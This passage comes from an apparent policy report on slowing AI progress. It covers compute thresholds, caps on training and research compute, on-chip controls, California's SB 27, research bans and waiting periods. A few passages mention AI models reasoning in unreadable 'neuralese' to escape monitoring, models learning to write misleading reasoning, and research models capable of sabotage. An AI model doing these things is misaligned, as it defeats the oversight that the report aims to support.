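A developer can also train a model below the threshold and enlarge it afterwards, or fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run, and too many people do it for regulators to realistically track them all.

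Users can get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each task, either by letting it reason at length before it answers or by having it try many times and keeping the best result. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognise a success, which is easy when the task is, for example, to break into a computer. A threshold that counts only training compute does not cover this extra compute. Developers also use finished models to produce training data for new ones, and a law has to specify whether that compute counts as training.

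### The dispute over thresholds

Some critics would abandon compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, argues that training compute is an unreliable guide to how dangerous a model is and that the link between them keeps changing, so writing a fixed threshold into law is "shortsighted". In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of individual models, for example companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development. Such a rule would cover both a company's unreleased teacher models and its small distilled ones, and the company could not escape it by training more efficiently.

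Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter in a 2024 paper. They argued that training compute should identify the models that deserve closer scrutiny, but should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. The AI Act works roughly this way, because crossing its threshold leads to a risk assessment and not to a ban. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a compute threshold lets small companies see at once that the law does not concern them.

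This defence works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers lose only the cost of the assessment. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the policy. A slowdown mainly targets the first models to reach a new level of capability, which will usually come from the largest runs. A threshold that rises with the frontier can cover these models, but it cannot stop other developers from reaching the same level later with less compute. For that, a government needs tests of what models can do or rules about who may use them.

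Specialised models are an exception even at the frontier. Sastry and colleagues warn that a narrow model may have dangerous capabilities despite using little compute. To address this, the 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

### Caps on training runs

A cap makes training above a certain amount of compute illegal. Neither the EU nor the United States has adopted one. Algorithmic progress weakens a cap more than it weakens a reporting threshold. The most advanced developers continue to train above a reporting threshold, where regulators can see them, but a cap keeps all developers below it, and each improvement in methods increases what a legal run can achieve. To hold capability steady, an authority would have to lower the cap at the rate of algorithmic progress, somewhere between 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. If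 it assumed the lower rate and the higher one was correct, the effective compute of the most capable legal model would still almost triple each year.

The authority must also define what counts as a single training run. Developers refine models in stages, combine them and reuse their parts, so it can be unclear where one model ends and another begins. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for making compute counts harder to game, but they acknowledge that technical ambiguities still leave loopholes.

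A developer could also break a run into pieces. Ansari cites a calculation by RAND, an American research institute, that a developer could in theory have hidden BLOOM's training by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data, which normally requires very fast connections and keeps the chips in one place, but newer methods need far less communication. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The machines that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, inspectors could no longer find the largest runs by looking for the largest data centres.

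Even if every developer obeys a cap on training compute, they can still use as much compute as they like for experiments, so some proposals limit a company's total research compute.

### Controls built into hardware

Chips that enforced a cap themselves would reduce the need to trust developers' reports. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and sorted them by how close they are to use. They include inspections and export controls as well as chip features. The table lists some of them.

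| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, monitoring of electricity use, inspection of data centres, export controls |
| Near term: needs engineering but no basic research | Software that verifies a chip's location, a registry of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
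| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve, limits inside chips on how fast they exchange data |

All the controls usable now work from outside the chip, though some of the parts for internal controls exist. Nvidia's H100, for example, has counters that track its operations, a check that it runs only approved low-level software, and a protected mode that can certify what it is running. Nvidia designed these features for debugging and for the security of cloud customers, not to restrain the chip's owner. The chip's own low-level software can access the counters, so they are a weak safeguard against a determined owner. According to Ansari, the protected mode does not yet work across several chips at once, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands.

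Location checks are the closest to being ready for use. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in mainland China. Brass and Aarne estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. The system would help to enforce export controls, but it would not show what a chip is computing.

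An off-switch could enforce a cap more directly. In a design by Petrie, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits, each holding an allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the chip needs a new licence with a valid digital signature from the authority. If the allowance runs out, the circuits stop the chip by blocking essential functions. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that this estimate will prove too low once designers add protection against physical attacks.

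The controls can work without being unbreakable. A company will usually comply if tampering costs more than obeying, and even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. A state could do more damage by planting a flaw during manufacture. The controls also face a political obstacle, because a country that imports chips has good reason to refuse ones that a foreign government can switch off.

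Time is the greater problem for anyone who wants to slow AI soon. Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began in December 2026, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, other countries may make so many advanced chips that the present manufacturers could no longer impose a design on everyone. A government that wants to cap training runs before the 2030s will therefore have to rely on cloud records, electricity data and data centre inspections. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to regular inspections, though these require a lot of staff and cannot cover every site all the time.

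## Limits on the compute companies spend on research

A cap on individual training runs leaves most of a developer's research compute untouched, because final runs use only about a tenth of it. Calero's essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* relies on that figure, which comes from an estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation for two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These are shares of spending, and final runs' share of operations is higher because chips stand idle more often during experiments. If a dollar bought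 twice as many operations in final runs as in other research, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would be about 18% of operations.

Much of the remaining compute goes to experiments. Researchers try an idea on small models, repeat the test at larger sizes to see whether the gain holds, and drop the ideas that fail. AI agents that do research need compute to run and more compute for the experiments they propose. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company eventually uses 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data. A limit on research compute therefore slows algorithmic progress as well as training. The effect is largest if researchers have more ideas than they can test.

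A government that delays only training runs can make its own task harder, because researchers keep improving their methods during the delay. Lifland warns that the unused improvements could cause a burst of progress when the next run goes ahead. China could also steal them before then.

### Accounting for compute inside a company

To enforce a limit on research compute, someone has to know what a company's chips are doing. Larsen and Dean published a procedure for this in November 2026, with the warning that they were not very confident in any given detail. It works as follows:

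1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the user. For some jobs it also records the model, the data, a transcript and whether the output feeds into training.
2. AI classifiers and human reviewers decide whether each job contributed to capability research. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI agents that help with any of these.
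3. The company converts hours on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. If a newer chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,500. The company also estimates how much compute is idle because machines are spare, broken or not yet in use.
4. The company publishes the share of compute that goes to each use.
5. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

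Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it shifts compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse by customers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They also mark a small share of customer use, 2% in the first column, that feeds back into capabilities because the company trains on it. The invented company resembles at least one real one. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of it went to research, and the share that went to serving customers was estimated at less than a third.

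Classification is the hardest step, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean count such work as capability research. They think the exact definition matters little as long as companies cannot make large capability gains with compute from the other categories. Calero would count any compute that a company controls, and any access to outside models that it buys, if the results benefit its research. That rule covers compute used to generate artificial training data but may leave out, for example, compute used to run a model that helps the finance department.

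Lifland explains that auditors must verify that the jobs they can see match the company's claims and that no compute is hidden from them. For a rough check, they can subtract the compute used for customers from all the compute the company owns and compare the remainder with the compute it declares for research. This will not catch a company that labels research as serving customers. The AI Futures Project would prefer auditors to have the access of privileged employees, but thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

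Physical measurements could help check declarations. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current drawn by an AI chip for 23.4 hours and fitted a statistical model to the periods when the chip was idle or running a finished AI model. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so auditors would need a way to screen them. An operator could also make later training look normal by secretly training a model during the recording used to fit the statistical model.

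This method has a more basic problem when the limit is on research compute. An AI agent doing research is a finished model in use, so the current it draws may look much like that of a model serving customers. Auditors would still need the logs and transcripts to tell them apart. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-specialist's survey of the field by David (in Somerville) (2026), tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy. A limit that starts in 2027 will depend mainly on people with access to company records.

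### Minimum shares and caps

Disclosure alone does not slow AI development, but a government can combine it with limits on research compute. One option, from the AI Futures Project, is to require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

Under this design, auditors check that the company has published the code and results, so they do not have to decide whether a project is really about safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would bear the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

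Publication may also make the safety research less useful. Companies will hesitate to use their best code and methods in experiments they must publish, so researchers may study systems unlike the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% of compute for safety research and let researchers ask the auditors for permission to withhold particular details. It would raise the minimum once the research was advancing safety without advancing capabilities too much. Its modelling assumes that devoting 25% of compute to safety would still advance capabilities as much as devoting an extra 5% to capabilities research, which doubles the effective allowance for that research.

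A company could also get around the minimum for customers if an outside firm used its models to generate training data and sold the data back to it. The AI Futures Project would prevent this by forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customer data.

Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap on capability research would gain about a year. Companies could divide the other 85% as they like, so the cap is more flexible than the minimum shares, but it depends more on how research is classified. A company could escape the cap by labelling a capability project as safety research, whereas under the minimum shares it would also have to publish the project.

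Both designs limit the share of compute a company can use for research, so the permitted amount grows with the company's total compute. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a company's compute grew at that rate and a cap cut capability research from 64% to 15% of the total, the company would regain its original amount of research compute in a little over a year. It would still have less than a quarter of what it would have had without the cap. A government that wants to hold research compute constant has to lower the percentage every year or set the limit as a fixed amount.

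Another drawback of fixed shares, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges, is that they delay progress mainly while models are still relatively weak. The group thinks time is most valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. It would rather limit each company according to its assessed risk, if competent assessors existed. But a limit on compute requires less judgment, and a government can't as easily use it to punish a company it dislikes.

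### Combining a cap with a tax

Calero recommends combining three restrictions. The first is a hard cap on the total compute each company may use for research in a year. The second is a tax on research compute below the cap, with a rate that rises with use and an exemption for small users. The third is a limit on individual training runs, which stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one run. This limit also makes cheating harder, because a large training run is more difficult to pass off as serving customers than many small experiments are.

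Suppose a policy combines a tax on research compute with a cap, both set in dollars for simplicity. Each year, a company's first $5 billion of research compute is tax-free, the next $10 billion is taxed at 50%, the next $5 billion is taxed at 200%, and anything above $20 billion is illegal. A company that uses the full allowance pays $15 billion in tax. The last $5 billion of compute costs $15 billion including tax, so a company will buy it only if it expects that compute to be worth at least $15 billion.

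Calero's rule for choosing between a cap and a tax depends on how harm grows. If a small increase can turn a safe situation into a catastrophic one, a cap is better, because the government controls the quantity directly. Calero puts misalignment and catastrophic misuse in this class. If harm rises gradually, as it may when society has to adapt to many changes at once, a tax is better, because the most valuable work can continue. A tax also makes the cost to industry more predictable, but it weakens as research becomes more profitable and companies are willing to pay more.

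Research compute fits this rule only loosely. It determines how fast capabilities grow, not how high they go, so there is no known amount at which a company suddenly becomes dangerous. Calero answers that nobody knows where the dangerous capabilities lie, so a cap should keep growth slow enough for tests to catch them as they emerge. A cap on research compute therefore needs a testing programme.

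Calero also suggests raising a company's cap if it can show that it would manage faster progress safely. This would give companies a commercial reason to do safety work, because the work would earn them more research compute.

### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, in the California legislature. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill is still a proposal, and the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Lawmakers introduced several other AI bills the same day as SB 27, including a moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's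 *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examine the bill in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They have criticisms, but they support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it. The table gives the bill's main provisions.

| Provision | Start | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap | April 1, 2027 | Limits the share of compute a company may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The percentage is blank. |
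| Waiting period | April 1, 2027 | Bars a company from using a model in frontier AI research for a set time after its weights last changed. The length is blank. |
| Regulator's powers | July 2027 | Let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of compute for safety. |
| Independent verification | October 1, 2028 | Requires outside checks of the companies' reports. |

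The cap and the waiting period apply to "very large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. Anthropic qualifies easily, since more than half of its $8.9 billion in compute spending over six months went to research. The bill targets the five fastest-moving companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

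During the waiting period, a company may train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It may not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs and trains frontier models.

Companies would also publish monthly reports on what their models can do and how they divide their compute. The reports would have to include staff surveys on topics such as how much AI speeds up employees' work. Lifland and colleagues expect the reports to account for only a small part of the slowdown, not counting their value for verification.

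The regulator, the Office of Emergency Services, would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the bill, finds that the office could also impose speed limits on capabilities and perhaps absolute limits. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, by seeking court orders or fines. The maximum fine per violation per day is $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is also blank, and it matters because a fine of $1 million a day would add less than 1% to Anthropic's costs. Josh You puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day.

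### Gaps that supporters found in the bill

Lifland and colleagues worry most that companies could do their AI research with small models, because the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They think a new model below that threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that a waiting period of several months would allow.

Whether a company would gain capability by switching to exempt models depends on how much compute its older models used. If methods improve tenfold a year, a new run of 10^25 FLOP matches a run of about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP from nine months earlier. If they improve 60-fold a year, the fastest catch-up estimate, it matches one of about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A company whose older models used much more compute than that would lose capability by switching, at least at first. The loophole would be wider if a company could distil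 its newest large model into a small one without breaking the waiting period. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

The same threshold also leaves a loophole in the definition of which companies are covered. Only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, so a company could escape the cap altogether by moving enough of its research to smaller models.

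Verification also starts 18 months after the cap. Until then, companies report their own figures and the regulator has no power to audit them. Legislators could start the audits earlier and limit the first ones to checking whether a company has declared all its compute.

The bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. A chip performs more operations per second when it handles numbers with fewer bits. Denain and Wu assume peak speeds for Nvidia's H800 of 0.99 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1.51 quadrillion at 8 bits. Suppose a company uses half of its H800s to serve customers at 8 bits and the other half for research at 16 bits, and keeps them equally busy. Research then takes 50% of the chip-hours but only 40% of the operations. A company with several kinds of chip has more ways to lower its reported research share, which is unfair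 to competitors with only one. Calero prefers to count operations because spending and chip-hours seem easier to manipulate. The example suggests that a law should prescribe how to count whichever unit it uses.

Companies might also outsource their research. A startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any waiting period, and the startup's compute would not count towards the developer's cap. The developer could then obtain the results. Calero's rule of counting the model access a company buys from others would cover some of this, but not a startup that pays for its own compute and later sells its discoveries.

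Even without these gaps, Lifland and colleagues fear the bill would do too little and come too late. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks there is an even chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would begin. Even an April start would be very fast for a legislature that begins work in January.

### Objections to the bill and to research caps

Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but expects some very good objections to its main provisions. Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator and early sceptic, supports other parts of the bill but worries about capping the fraction of compute that companies spend on research. The concern is reasonable, because a company can raise the amount of compute it is allowed to use for research by buying more chips to serve customers, which favours companies with large existing businesses over those that mostly do research.

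A low cap would also shock the industry. Suppose Anthropic still uses at least half of its compute for research, and the legislature chooses a cap of 15%. At its third-quarter spending rate, Anthropic would have to find another use for about $14 billion of compute a year. It could lower its prices to attract customers, do more safety research, or buy fewer chips. Calero warns that too low a cap might devastate the industry, while too high a cap would have no effect until companies reached it. Legislators could start with a mild cap and tighten it on a published schedule, though this would delay the slowdown the bill's supporters want.

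Mowshowitz also expects critics to call the bill regulatory capture, meaning that large companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. That charge is hard to sustain against the cap, which restricts only the largest developers and is more likely to help their smaller competitors. Calero points out that company-level caps hold back the leaders while others catch up, which makes some risks worse. Methods also spread between companies through publications and other channels, so a cap on each company may slow the whole field less than it slows the leaders. Calero suggests that a cap on the whole field might also be necessary.

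Companies object to slowing down alone. Anthropic's share-offering document, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, treats pacing, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, as something the whole industry must do. It also describes AI that improves AI as necessary for the company to keep up with its rivals. A law that binds every large American developer answers much of this objection, but companies could still object that developers beyond California's reach would not be bound.

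A final danger is giving a government such broad powers. Calero describes the worry that officials with the authority to slow AI will do so even when another tool would be better. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier because officials might implement it badly or too aggressively, but now accepts that risk because self-improving AI could be less than a year away. Legislators who share this fear but want a cap could write the percentage and its schedule into the law, and require a new vote before the Office of Emergency Services imposes any other kind of limit.

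## Limits on algorithms and on AI that does AI research

Caps on research compute slow the search for better methods but leave researchers free to pursue any method. Governments can control algorithms more directly, mainly by restricting which methods researchers look for, who learns of them, or whether AI systems may help with the search. These restrictions are harder to enforce than limits on chips because methods are easy to copy and researchers take them along when they change jobs.

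Research on methods also leaves few physical traces. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed can perform that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

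Many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, however, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need large clusters, which are much easier to find. Scher estimates that probably only tens of thousands of people worldwide have the necessary skills. This small number helps inspectors, but it will help less as AI systems take over research, because a copy of a model is harder to detect than a person. Close surveillance of AI systems does, though, raise fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

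### Bans on research and on kinds of model

The most detailed case for banning research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a limit on training compute will fail if methods keep improving. Their draft forbids clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks just as fast. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

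Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump, or an approach to AI that needs far less compute than current ones, could undermine the agreement with little warning.

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances general-purpose AI towards superintelligence and research that would help people evade inspection, such as methods for training a model across many scattered sites. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Developers authorized to train medium-sized models would have to use methods from an approved list.

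Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban. For companies that declare themselves, Scher favours automated review of their code and of the work they give to AI models. For secret projects, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are likely to be most effective. A third check relies on the need for scale. Inspectors read the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody knew before the ban. A secret group that found a better method on eight chips would then reveal itself if it used the method on a large monitored cluster. It could still use the method in a secret data centre, so Scher considers undeclared data centres the most difficult problem.

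Scher leaves open which research to ban, but a legislature would have to decide. It could require researchers to register their plans in advance, though nobody can reliably predict what a line of research will lead to. Better training data is especially hard to regulate, because it can make a model more dangerous and inspectors may struggle to recognise it. Among other measures, Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data so that the model does not become good at AI research. That limit would also weaken the programming assistants that many companies sell.

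A ban on a kind of model is easier to define. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which lets people and monitoring software look for signs of trouble. A model could instead reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read. METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether they used designs of this kind, and all four said no, according to a METR evaluator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If so, a ban on neuralese would not initially require them to change their models.

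A ban on models with unreadable reasoning would slow AI more if such reasoning turned out to be much more efficient. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. At the rates of algorithmic progress estimated earlier, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes between one and two years to achieve, so the ban could slow AI considerably as well as keep it easier to monitor.

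A ban on designs would not guarantee that a model's written reasoning is honest. If developers reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to write what they want to see. According to Planned Obsolescence, many companies have said they intend to avoid too much of this pressure, and several have reported applying some by accident. Legislators would also have to regulate training practices and give inspectors access to the training records.

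### Keeping methods from spreading

Governments can also let research continue but keep the results from rivals. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that thieves may take algorithmic secrets to build their own models, and that testing a model before its release does little to prevent theft. Methods are harder to protect than weights, because a company can watch for anyone copying the enormous file that holds a large model's weights, but an important method may be short enough to remember. Scher thinks that if the leading companies neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would know only what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier. Secrecy would delay rivals at first but would not stop them from making their own discoveries.

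Existing US laws could serve as precedents for restricting the publication of AI research. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapon design information by default, a doctrine called "born secret". The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that bear on national security. For AI, Scher suggests that high-risk companies and researchers submit their results for review before publication, perhaps with automated classifiers to speed it up. This would be harder than reviewing nuclear research, because the same training method can improve both a medical model and a hacking tool.

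China has proposed export controls that cover AI technology as well as hardware. Its draft of October 16, 2026 lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the government adopts a final list, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, as ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

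The exemption is sensible, since no government can recall a published method, but it limits what the controls can achieve. The best Chinese models are often free for anyone to download and study. The licensing requirement for new open-source exports could matter more, because officials could intervene before a release. Like American controls on chips, the Chinese controls would mainly slow developers abroad and leave those at home free to continue.

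A slowdown in the United States can itself reduce the spread of methods to China. The AI Futures Project points out that if American companies develop new methods and models more slowly, Chinese companies have less to steal and weaker models to distil from.

### Compulsory publication

Secrecy also hides dangerous work from people who might object to it. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would instead require "total research transparency". Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run any experiment that a company's own researchers can run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. If one participant objected to another's work, they would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

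Publication helps people decide what to restrict and check that developers comply, but it does not slow anyone by itself. The evaluator at Planned Obsolescence supports publication after running METR's investigation of the risk that companies lose control of their AI. METR had to show that each question was clearly connected to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

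With full publication, outsiders would not have to know in advance what to ask. Regulators could use broader rules, because researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and motive to point out breaches. Companies would also find it harder to build a secret loyalty to themselves into models that governments or armies rely on.

The post acknowledges that publication would cost companies extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Publication would also let the slowest developers copy the fastest, which defeats the purpose of a slowdown unless something else restrains them. Secrecy is therefore safer for a country that slows down while its rivals do not. If the rivals accept limits on compute that inspectors can verify, publication becomes less risky, because they have less opportunity to exploit what they learn.

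Embedded evaluators are a compromise, since they can examine a company's methods without revealing them to competitors. But a few people bound by confidentiality then have to notice what thousands of outside experts might have noticed. A government could reduce this weakness by requiring companies to publish facts that matter for safety but help competitors little, such as whether they train on a model's written reasoning and how much of their research AI performs. Companies could still keep secret the methods that make training more efficient.

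### Waiting periods

A government can restrict the AI systems that help find new methods, rather than the methods themselves. Banning all use of AI in AI research would cover a lot of routine work. Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models for tasks such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, he imagines models that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should allow it. He proposes separating the two with a waiting period, during which people can examine a new model before it helps build the next one.

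The proposals differ in length and in what they cover.

| Proposal | Length | When the clock starts | What is blocked | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could lengthen it | End of training | Use of a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models | Other uses |
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | End of training | Use of a model that advances the frontier in research to improve future models | Safety and security work |
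| AI Futures Project | About nine months | End of training | Use of the model to conduct or assist AI research | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |
| Anna Wang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Filing of the model's fingerprint with an auditor | All use inside the company | Safety testing, further training of the same model, emergencies |

Anthropic announced its rule on November 30, 2026. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called it an experiment that may grow longer. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security work is exempt. Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Unlike the rule, the postponement delays the creation of a model and leaves researchers free to use the ones they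 already have.

A clock that starts at the end of training is hard to apply when training never quite ends. Developers often go on adjusting a model after the main run, and a company could let the waiting period pass and then retrain the model into something more capable. SB 27, the bill before California's legislature, would prevent this by counting the wait from the last change to the model's weights. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, ties the wait to one exact version of the model:

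1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.
2. The developer calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of the checkpoint's weights and files it with an auditor. This starts the clock.
3. For the set number of days, employees may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. They may also continue training it.
4. After that, employees may use the checkpoint for other work.

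Even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash, so the auditor can check that the developer has deployed the same version it tested. The auditor does not need to keep a copy of the weights, which would be another target for thieves.

Wang's rule covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints exceeds a minimum level of capability and is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer who wrongly claims that a model is not covered would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if the checkpoint could counter a harmful model that was already causing damage. A higher body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

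Wang allows training to continue because a ban would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and would let unused methods accumulate during the wait. The drawback is that the rule does not create gaps in development. Under a ten-day rule, a company that submits a checkpoint every week can start using a new one every week after the first ten days. Its researchers never have to stop, although the model they use is always at least ten days old.

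Wang's broad restriction is also simpler to enforce than the narrower ones. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, auditors have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research. The group thinks auditors could learn to do this, but it would drop the exemptions for safety research if companies abused them. Under Wang's rule, auditors only have to recognise safety testing, because all other internal use is forbidden until the wait ends.

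### How long to wait

A delay for testing has to last as long as the tests take. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. That is four weeks, twice as long as Anthropic's rule allows. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would leave time for such tests and for some repairs afterwards. Wang expects the necessary time to grow, because some problems appear only when many copies of a model work together or when a model works on a long task.

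If the wait is meant to slow research, its effect depends mainly on how far the permitted models lag behind the newest. Suppose time horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, and companies improve their models continuously. The newest model can then handle tasks about 5% longer than a 14-day-old model can, 1.3 times as long as a 90-day-old model can, and 2.4 times as long as a nine-month-old model can. If horizons double twice as fast, the last two figures rise to 1.8 and 5.9 times.

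Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, attribute the modest delay to this small lag. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei makes the more limited claim that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in the nine-month rule having more effect when progress is faster. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should find the rule easier to accept, since it would have little effect if they are right. It would also delay the point at which the models doing AI research are capable of sabotaging it. The public would probably be able to use new models before a company's own researchers could, which would give society more time to react.

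In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland judges caps on research compute about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, he would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

### Requiring public release first

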